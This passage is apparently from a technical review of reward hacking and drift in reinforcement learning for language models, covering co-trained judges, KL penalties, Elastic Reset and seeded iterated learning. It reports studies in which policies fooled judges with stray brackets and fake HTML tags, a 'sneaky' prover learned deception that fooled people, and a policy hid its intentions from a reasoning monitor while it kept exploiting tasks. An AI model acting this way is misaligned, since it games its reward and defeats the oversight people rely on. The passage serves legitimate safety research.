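One check per text would be enough if the critic were perfect. With the actual, imperfect critic, the share of an 8-billion-parameter policy's claims that were true rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7 per cent and used 5.7 times as many checks.

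Wu and colleagues then took the design apart, using a smaller policy.

| Training | True claims per text | False claims per text | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.62 |
| Fact-checker replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.61 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.83 |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.82 |

Training with random verdicts achieved nothing, which shows how much depends on tying the verdicts to something outside the two models. The results with the updated and frozen critics are closer than the paper suggests. The frozen critic led to the highest share of true claims, but partly because the policy wrote fewer claims. Whether five extra claims are worth one more error depends on how the biography will be used.

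FactScore provided both the training verdicts and the final scores, so it wasn't an outside evaluator. The code experiments had a better check because the critic proposed test cases that might break the policy's program, while standard benchmarks provided the final scores. The average benchmark score rose slightly, from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, the untrained model solved 150, the policy with a frozen critic solved 151, and the policy with a co-trained critic solved 153.

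### Provers, verifiers and people

The best test on people is an older OpenAI experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues wanted to make solutions to school mathematics problems easy for a reader to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover had to convince it with incorrect ones. Next, they trained the verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far and repeated the cycle.

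The known answers always took priority over the verifier's score. In the helpful role, any correct solution earned more than any incorrect one, and convincing the verifier only mattered among solutions that were equally correct. This rules out the usual kind of reward hacking, in which a convincing wrong answer earns the most.

Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems, though fewer than a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". People with limited time, who had played no part in the training, judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on.

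The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Its errors grew subtler as the verifier improved, but the people had not been trained to spot them. A co-trained judge can become harder to fool while the policy gets better at fooling other judges. Only the sneaky prover was rewarded for deception in this game, but a method that rewards convincing answers without checking exactly whether they are correct could produce the same skill unintentionally.

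### Learning to recognise reference texts

Many kinds of writing can't be checked exactly, but good examples of them are plentiful. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). The judge sees one text at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference collection rather than the policy. That probability is the policy's reward. The judge then trains on a mixture of reference texts and the policy's latest outputs, each labelled by source.

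This can stop a trick from spreading. Suppose the judge sees equal numbers of texts from each source, and a feature has probability $p$ in the reference texts and $\pi$ in the policy's. The best possible estimate for a text, given only that it has this feature, is

$$D=\frac{p}{p+\pi}.$$

If 10 per cent of the reference texts contain a stock phrase and 5 per cent of the policy's do, a text with the phrase gets a reward of 0.67. If the policy starts using the phrase in 90 per cent of its texts, the reward drops to 0.10 once the judge is updated. A frozen judge would keep giving the phrase the same reward however common it became.

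Bou and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with exact answers. They kept these answers out of the policy's reward and used them to measure its success on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Policy | Judge of the same size | Larger judge | Trained on exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply four-digit numbers | 0.6B | 0.86 | 0.95 (4B) | 0.94 |
| Write code that reaches a target number | 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.88 (32B) | 0.86 |
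| Work out a molecule's formula | 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 (32B) | 0.68 |

An exact outside evaluator therefore confirmed the gains, but matching the exact reward on the coding task required a judge nearly 20 times the size of the policy. With smaller judges on that task, the policy levelled off or got worse. The RAL runs were also longer than the runs with exact rewards, and the differences in the top two rows are within the margins of error. On the formula task, imitating the reference answers scored 0.95, better than any of these methods.

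The researchers then asked an 8-billion-parameter policy to write research abstracts without specifying a subject. All the reference abstracts were biomedical. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical too, and they stayed varied. With a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. This happened even though Haiku's instructions named the reference abstracts' field. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the two judges were different models and gave different kinds of reward. Haiku also did the final sorting by subject, while a separate model measured variety.

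In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 235-billion-parameter judge to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD then saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They were wrong 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Their error rate was 44 per cent for the policy before training, and 21 to 37 per cent for three leading commercial models. Five language models that had played no part in training made fewer errors, but their error rate rose from at most 4 per cent to 35.

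Outside evaluators confirmed that the abstracts became more realistic, but they did not assess the quality of the science. The policy was given only the title, so it had to invent any preliminary findings it included, yet in later abstracts it based its hypotheses on such findings. A judge that rewards resemblance to real grant proposals will also reward hypotheses based on invented findings.

### One model as policy and judge

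In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a single language model is both the policy and the judge. It writes several answers to each prompt, grades them against written instructions, and is then trained to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest. The updated model writes and grades the next batch of answers.

Using the same model as policy and judge can help if grading is easier than writing, for example if the model often forgets a requirement but notices the omission when it grades. But if it gets a sum wrong in the same way in both roles, it will reward its own mistake, and nothing in the training loop can correct it. Singh and colleagues also report that language-model judges are known to be biased toward their own text. In Zhou's experiment, a policy trained on its own verdicts came to approve more of its solutions without getting more of them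 right.

When one model both writes and judges answers, reference answers give it an outside standard. Bou and colleagues describe an earlier method, RARO, in which the model compares its own answers with reference answers. RARO's reported accuracy stayed below that of training on exact checks, while RAL, which uses a separate and larger judge, matched it. Separating the two roles may therefore help, but the methods also differ in other ways.

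### How updated judges fail

Updating the judge introduces problems that freezing it avoids, including cycling. In the grant experiment, the policy would find a feature that fooled the judge, the judge would learn to recognise it, and the policy would move on to another. The judge's accuracy on the latest abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, and the policy's success with the outside models fluctuated too, so the quality of the final policy depends partly on when training stops.

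Bou and colleagues used two methods to steady this run. They mixed the policy's old outputs into the judge's training, and they scored the policy with a slowly moving average of the judge's weights:

$$\bar\phi\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\bar\phi+\tau\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the newly trained weights, $\bar\phi$ for the weights used for scoring, and $\tau$ for a number between 0 and 1. In all their experiments they could also skip updates when the judge became too accurate, because a judge that spots every fake gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

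A judge can also drift towards giving everything the same verdict. In *RL Tango*, most early solutions were wrong, so the judge quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution, with each solution weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of its kind. With 25 correct solutions and 225 wrong ones, each correct solution would count three times as much as each wrong one.

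Leniency is more likely when the judge shares the policy's reward, as a co-trained listener does, or is the same model as the policy. The critic in Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gains nothing from accepting a false claim. But a rising acceptance rate doesn't prove that a judge has become lenient. In the multiplication task, the RAL judge's accuracy fell almost to chance because the policy's answers had become nearly indistinguishable from correct ones. Distinguishing this from leniency required the exact check.

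A judge trained only on the latest outputs may forget older tricks, which the policy can then use again. Keeping old examples in the training data is a simple precaution, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment it worked better than using only the latest labels. The judge in the grant experiment trained on old outputs as well as new ones, and it continued to recognise the old tricks.

Old examples don't correct a blind spot that the judge shares with the source of its labels. If FactScore wrongly accepts a claim, the critic gets no reward for questioning it, the policy gets no penalty for repeating it, and the final score doesn't reveal the error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies and judges that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

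Strengthening the judge can also lead the policy to hide its reward hacking. The survey describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model detected reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the policy's reasoning. When that model's judgments became part of the reward, the policy learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept exploiting the tasks.

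## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model prevent drift?

The most common anchor penalizes the policy for moving away from its reference model and leaves the judge unchanged. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) traces this KL penalty to two papers by Jaques and colleagues, one in 2017 and one in 2019 that trained dialogue models, and to Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarization in 2020, and it then became standard in chatbot training.

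### The best policy under the penalty

Write $y$ for an output, $r(y)$ for the judge's score and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best policy, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) combines the two terms into a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

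The values in the numerator don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

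Suppose the starting model produces a quirk once in a thousand answers, and the judge gives the quirk a reward of 1 and every ordinary answer 0.5. At the optimum, the odds of the quirk are $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times its starting odds.

| Weight of the penalty ($\beta$) | Quirk's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 99.6% |

No finite penalty weight, including those in the table, keeps the quirk at its original 0.1 per cent. The quirk also spreads abruptly as the weight falls, going from occasional to the policy's normal behaviour when $\beta$ is halved from 0.1 to 0.05. Starting out rare does little to prevent this. The quirk appears in more than half the answers once $\beta$ drops below 0.072, and a quirk that started a thousand times rarer would do so below 0.036.

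A penalty for leaving the starting model slows the spread of a rare quirk and limits its final share, but doesn't remove it. During training, an output's reward after the penalty is $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The logarithm is zero at the start, so the penalty doesn't stop the quirk from taking hold, but it grows as the quirk spreads. With $\beta=0.1$, the quirk's net reward has fallen from 1 to 0.514 by the time it appears in 13 per cent of answers. Ordinary answers then have the same net reward, so the quirk stops spreading.

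### Outputs with equal rewards

The penalty is better suited to the other cause of drift, in which many codes earn the same reward as ordinary language. If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula multiplies both by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model. A policy that could say either "sofa" or "piano" for the same reward would keep its original preference for "sofa". In theory, any positive $\beta$ is enough to preserve that preference. With $\beta=0$, the objective doesn't involve the starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this allows catastrophic forgetting.

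This protection depends on the rewards staying equal. Once a co-trained listener has learned to read "piano" as "sofa", saying "piano" for a sofa may earn as much reward as saying "sofa", or more. In the picture game, the penalty restored most of the grammar, but people still understood the policy less well than they had before its reward training.

The penalty can also preserve the starting model's flaws. In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty made the policy hack less than its starting model did. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty kept the policy close to the starting model's mix of right answers and hacks.

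### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a case in which a policy can gain as much reward as it likes while paying almost no penalty. It requires a heavy-tailed reward. If $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that an answer from the starting model scores above $x$, the reward is heavy-tailed when

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

In other words, very high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that for any such reward with a finite mean, and for any reward level and positive KL limit you choose, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

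Suppose one in $t^3$ of the starting model's answers scores above $t$, so one in a million scores above 100. A policy that gives such answers one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, gains roughly a point or more of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could get a similar gain by giving answers that score above 10,000 one time in ten thousand, with a divergence of only 0.0017. If those scores are errors, the policy is no more useful than before. With a light tail, where the probability of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same two changes would produce divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so the policy couldn't keep the penalty small this way.

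The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. The paper's measurements also give little sign that current reward models meet the theorem's condition. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, but the other scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed.

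They then searched for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from Starling. The best one they found was so improbable under the starting model that using it for 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 to the KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. There are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so a better search might find worse errors in Starling's scores.

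A judge with a fixed scale, such as a rubric grader that scores from 0 to 1, cannot have a heavy tail. But a fixed scale doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the first example, the quirk took over with a reward of only 1. The paper's guarantee for independent errors doesn't help much here either because, according to the paper, real errors probably depend on quality.

### Harmless and harmful changes

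KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement, so the penalty treats a rare but excellent answer exactly like the quirk. In the summarization experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting model but limited its exploration. A method that instead held back updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak score from the gold judge.

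The penalty is also weak at restoring behaviour that the policy has almost stopped producing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a model that either answers a question or declines, with points deducted for wrong answers. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that it answers, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. The slope of the KL divergence, which determines how strongly the penalty pulls the policy back, is

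$$\sigma'(v)\,(v-v_0).$$

Suppose the model first answers 95 per cent of questions ($v_0=3$). When that share has fallen to 50 per cent, the penalty's slope has a size of 0.75. At 0.25 per cent, the size is only 0.02, although the policy is much further from where it started. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence would fix this, giving a slope of about 0.95 at 0.25 per cent, but standard chatbot training doesn't use that version.

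### Experiments with and without the penalty

How much the penalty helps depends heavily on whether the policy can exploit the reward. The clearest comparison is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. The reward came from either a program that checked answers and formatting or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems each policy solved.

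| Policy and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty made the smaller policy worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy was useful only when trained with the penalty. Without it, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which ruined the larger policy. Even with the penalty, the larger policy reached only 55.5 per cent with the judge, far below the 72.4 per cent it reached with the program. The larger policies had only one run per setting.

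The gradient penalty in the last column doesn't use a reference model. It subtracts a multiple of $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$, the squared size of the gradient of the average reward. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a score that jumps when an answer gains a few brackets is probably wrong, and that their method steers training away from such jumps. In one run against the judge, the gradient grew just as hacking began. They warn that the method could fail if a judge overrates a broad range of answers, because the gradient would then be small even though the reward was wrong.

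*Correlated Proxies* reports a similar benefit from the KL penalty in chatbot training, using a large reward model as the gold judge and a smaller one for training. The starting policy's gold score was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81.

These results seem to conflict with earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues' policy hacked its judge at every penalty weight they tried, and Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early. The scale of the reward may explain part of the difference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) explains that the penalty's strength depends on $\beta$ divided by the scale of the reward. If training used Liu and colleagues' 0-to-9 scores without rescaling them, one extra point at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A weight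 that seems strict can therefore restrain the policy very little. The penalty's effect also varies with the task. In a film-review task, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger weights gave a better trade-off between reward and drift but slowed training.

### Chi-squared and other distances

A different measure of distance can make rare outputs more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* proposes the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm:

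$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right].$$

The paper subtracts a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the reward. If a policy always gives an output that the starting model gave one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the square root of chi-squared is 31.6. If the starting model gave that output one time in a million, they are 13.8 and 1,000. Making the output a thousand times rarer therefore doubles the KL divergence but multiplies the square root of chi-squared by about 32.

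This choice comes with a guarantee. Let $\tilde R$ be the judge's average score and $R$ the average true reward, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change from the starting policy. Let $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the judge's score and the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, and $\rho>0$ their correlation. Then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

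If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward must have risen. This suggests a penalty weight of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a better judge needs a weaker penalty.

In the earlier example of flattering nonsense, where half the starting answers were good and 1 per cent were nonsense, the suggested penalty weight is 0.049. Switching entirely to nonsense raises the judge's average score by 0.25 but incurs a penalty of 0.49, for a net loss. Switching entirely to good answers raises the score by 0.15 and incurs a penalty of only 0.05. The penalty discourages the first change and allows the second because good answers were already common. A rare but excellent answer would be penalised as much as equally rare nonsense.

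In the chatbot experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a gold score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27), so the experiment is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models. The evidence for both penalties also comes from a gold reward model rather than from human judgments.

Over a long interaction, a penalty on individual actions can miss small changes that together lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the best KL penalty on actions left the true reward at −73,400, close to its starting value of −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of situations and actions that the policy produced raised it to −47,600. For a single chatbot answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing these combinations, but the researchers expect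 the two to differ in conversations with several turns.

### Which training recipes still use it

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, finds that most papers keep a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as typical for training on human preferences, with the penalty spread over the tokens and the reward model's score added at the end.

Developers differ more on whether to use the penalty when training on checked answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it there so that the policy could move further from its starting model, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program checks the answers reliably, because the policy has few judging errors to exploit and the penalty can slow learning. Dropping it is riskier when a reward model or language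 model judges the answers.

Developers who keep the penalty often give it a small weight. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value for training on checked answers. In the invented example, that weight would let the quirk spread to 99.6 per cent of answers. The comparison is only rough because many algorithms rescale rewards.

A small penalty can still keep training stable. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, needed one to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty also caused a collapse when rewards were sparse, but that penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy. The result supports limiting sudden changes, and provides little evidence about whether a penalty for leaving the starting model prevents gradual drift.

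### Moving the reference model

As a policy improves, its distance from a fixed reference model grows, and the penalty can eventually dominate training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The policy can then keep learning, but the penalty no longer keeps it close to the original model.

If training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the starting model, every round multiplies an output's probability by another $e^{r/\beta}$. After $m$ rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of $\beta/m$, so each replacement weakens the protection. In the quirk example with $\beta=0.1$, the share is 13 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after two.

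Moving the reference model can work better than keeping it fixed and weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to choose between each policy's summary and a reference summary.

| Policy | Wins with fixed reference | Wins with moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
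| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no penalty with a fixed reference worked as well as moving the reference. The researchers think that training for a long time between replacements of the reference leads the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. But in their experiments on general instructions, moving the reference was slightly better than keeping it fixed for one policy size and worse for the other two.

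Zhang and Ba update the reference gradually by making it a running average of the policy's weights. On questions that required a search engine, this raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's average score from 31.2 to 34.8 per cent. The rewards came from known answers rather than a judge's scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether a moving reference prevents a policy from exploiting a judge. For image generators, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method that combines a moving reference with extra penalties on images whose scores are uncertain, and so targets likely errors.

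### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues' method, Elastic Reset, moves the policy back toward the original model instead of updating the reference model. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. At set intervals, it replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the original model. The policy loses some of its recent changes but doesn't start over.

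They tested it on the French–English–German translation game, with larger models than Lee and colleagues used. The table gives average BLEU scores from five runs.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| English writer fixed, German writer trained | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Both trained, no anchor | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Both trained, KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Both trained, Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

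Elastic Reset kept the English as good as the fixed writer's and lost only 0.3 points of the German score. The KL penalty recovered 1.2 of the 6.7 points of English lost without an anchor. That penalty used a separate model of English as its reference, whereas Elastic Reset returned the translator to its own earlier weights and also included a very small KL penalty.

The timing of the last reset helped Elastic Reset's final scores. Resets came every 23,000 steps in a run of 50,000, so the last measurement was only 4,000 steps after a reset, before the English had much time to drift again. But Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared the methods throughout training, and at every German score Elastic Reset reached, its English was better than the other methods'.

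The results with language models are less decisive. When GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews more positively, Elastic Reset scored 0.611 for positive sentiment and the KL penalty scored 0.596. Their perplexity on real reviews was also similar, and both differences are within the margins of error. Elastic Reset without a penalty roughly matched the best result with a penalty, so resets may be able to replace the penalty in some tasks.

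In the largest test, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learned to answer technical questions by training against a reward model fitted to users' votes. Both methods used the same KL penalty.

| Training | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| KL penalty and Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

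The 3.2-point difference on HumanEval is only about five programming problems. The reward gains are averaged over three reward models, which were trained on the same kind of votes and may share the training judge's errors. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss over-optimisation because they had no gold judge or human evaluators. The resets clearly preserved the English in the translation game, but it is still unknown whether people would prefer the chatbot trained with resets.

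## Do human data, imitation and frozen language modules keep behaviour intact?

The KL penalty and Elastic Reset both keep a policy close to its starting model. Developers can instead train the policy on human examples between reward updates, assuming that the examples resemble the situations where it might drift. They can also have the policy imitate a copy of itself that has trained on the task only briefly, assuming that useful changes are easier to learn than odd ones. Or they can use the reward to update only the parts of the model that don't write sentences, assuming that the drift would otherwise happen in the part that does.

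### Alternating reward with human examples

The negotiation bots' schedule of four reward updates to one supervised update is a form of supervised self-play. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use this term in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* for any method that combines self-play with supervised updates on examples of experts doing the task in the target language. The target language has to fit the examples and earn a high reward. Many other codes would also earn a high reward, but the examples should rule out most of them.

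Lowe and colleagues tested this in two games. In one, a speaker described objects with six properties, using an artificial language that had one word for each property value. In the other, a listener used an English caption to pick a photograph out of ten. They scored the trained listener on how well it understood the target language, so the results don't show whether people would understand the trained speaker.

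Models did better when they learned from examples first than when they invented a language through self-play and had it corrected afterwards. A game with ten objects and ten words shows why. When the models first learned a few words from examples, self-play then assigned the unused words to the remaining objects. In the opposite order, the examples corrected only the words they covered, and two words could end up naming the same object.

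In the photograph game, models also did much worse when training dropped the examples once self-play began than when it kept returning to them, either at random or in fixed blocks. The listener's English usually got worse after each block of self-play, then recovered to a higher level after the next block of examples. Freezing the speaker for part of the training helped slightly. The differences between the alternating schedules were small, though, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in other tasks. Models that started with 10,000 captions ended up closer to English than models that started with 1,000.

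Human examples and the KL penalty discourage different kinds of change. If $H$ is the distribution of human sentences, the average supervised loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim H}[\log\pi(y)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi)+\text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the entropy of the human text. Human language comes first in this divergence, as it does in Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift. The loss therefore climbs steeply when the policy stops writing things that people write, which is where the usual KL penalty is weakest.

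But the supervised loss rises very little when the policy adds something new. Suppose a policy gives a tenth of its probability to a quirk that never occurs in the human data, and keeps everything else in proportion. The loss rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, however bizarre the quirk is. The divergence in the KL penalty would rise by 0.37 if the starting model produced the quirk one time in a thousand, and by 1.06 if one time in a million. Human examples should therefore be better at preserving ordinary language than at preventing new quirks.

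### Imitating a briefly trained copy

Lu and colleagues object that supervised self-play depends on a fixed dataset, which may be small, noisy or only loosely related to the task. Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, doesn't use human data again after pretraining. For a speaker and a listener, it works like this:

1. Start with a student speaker and a student listener that already know the language, and copy both to make two teachers.
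2. Train the teachers together on the task for $k_1$ steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages, always choosing the most probable next word, and train the student speaker to imitate them for $k_2$ steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to do the task with it for $k_2'$ steps.
5. Copy the updated students to make new teachers, and repeat.

In the French–English–German translation game, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps in each round, but the student speaker imitated for only 200.

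The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. People who learn a language from limited examples pick up its regular patterns more easily than its exceptions, so irregularities tend to disappear over the generations. A short imitation phase is meant to have the same effect. Suppose the teacher has learned to write in the style of captions but has begun adding a stray word to one message in twenty, a different word each time. Nearly every example moves the student towards the caption style, while the stray words pull its weights in different directions and have little combined effect. But if the teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student could learn that consistent error as easily as a correct word.

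The table compares this method with a version of supervised self-play that adds a weighted supervised loss to the task loss at every step. The last column shows how often a separate model could use the English message to find the right picture among 20.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| English writer fixed | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
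| Both trained, no anchor | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Human data, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Human data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Human data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

(These figures come from the point in each run with the best German score. In their text, Lu and colleagues give a gain of 11.32 German points and a smaller loss of 10.2 English points for training without an anchor.)

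Seeded iterated learning gained 12.6 points in German with no loss in English. Its English became more fluent than before the game, as measured by a separate language model, but no better at identifying the picture. This would be expected from a method that filters out irregularities but doesn't check meaning directly.

The results of supervised self-play depend heavily on the weight given to human data, because the English drifted when the weight was too low and German performance was held back when it was too high. At a weight of 1, supervised self-play came within a point of seeded iterated learning in German and did slightly better on both English measures, so a well-chosen weight nearly removes the difference between the methods.

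Other tests support the idea that imitation does the filtering. In most rounds, the student's English was more fluent than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score began falling at once, so the method protects English only while it is running. In a simpler game, a middling $k_1$ worked best, because short teacher-training phases interrupted the teachers' learning and long ones let them drift too far. Longer imitation did harm only when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities. Using only the teacher's most probable words probably removes some of its odd habits by itself.

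Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. People clearly preferred both anchored methods to training without an anchor. They preferred seeded iterated learning to the original translator 60 per cent of the time when they could see the French, but preferred the original translator 59 per cent of the time when they couldn't. Neither result is statistically significant, so although the method prevented the collapse, there is no firm evidence that people found its English better than the original translator's.

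### Combining imitation with human data

Lu, Singhal and colleagues returned to the translation game in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) and found a weakness in each method. Supervised self-play preserved the English for about 150,000 steps, then suddenly collapsed. A larger weight on the human data delayed the collapse or lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but although its speaker wrote acceptable English, it gave human translations a much lower probability than supervised self-play did.

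Lu and colleagues suspect that the collapse came from the mismatch between the human examples, which were transcripts of talks, and the game's picture captions. To check, they measured the cosine between the update from the task and the update from the human examples, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It hovered around zero at first, then turned negative when the English collapsed. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the conflict would cause drift.

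The combined method trains the teacher on both the task and the human data, while the student only imitates the teacher, so the student never receives two conflicting updates. Averaged over five runs, the combined method matched seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play in German, finished with the highest English score and avoided the collapse. It also gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. Mixing human examples into the student's imitation data worked less well, and the results depended heavily on the proportions.

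### Freezing the part that writes

The rerankers in the picture game and He and colleagues' strategy layer already kept the reward away from the wording, but the strategy layer relied on hand-written codes. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, had a model learn its own codes, called latent actions, from human dialogues. Given a conversation $c$, the model picks a code $z$ and then writes a reply $x$ from that code:

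$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid c).$$

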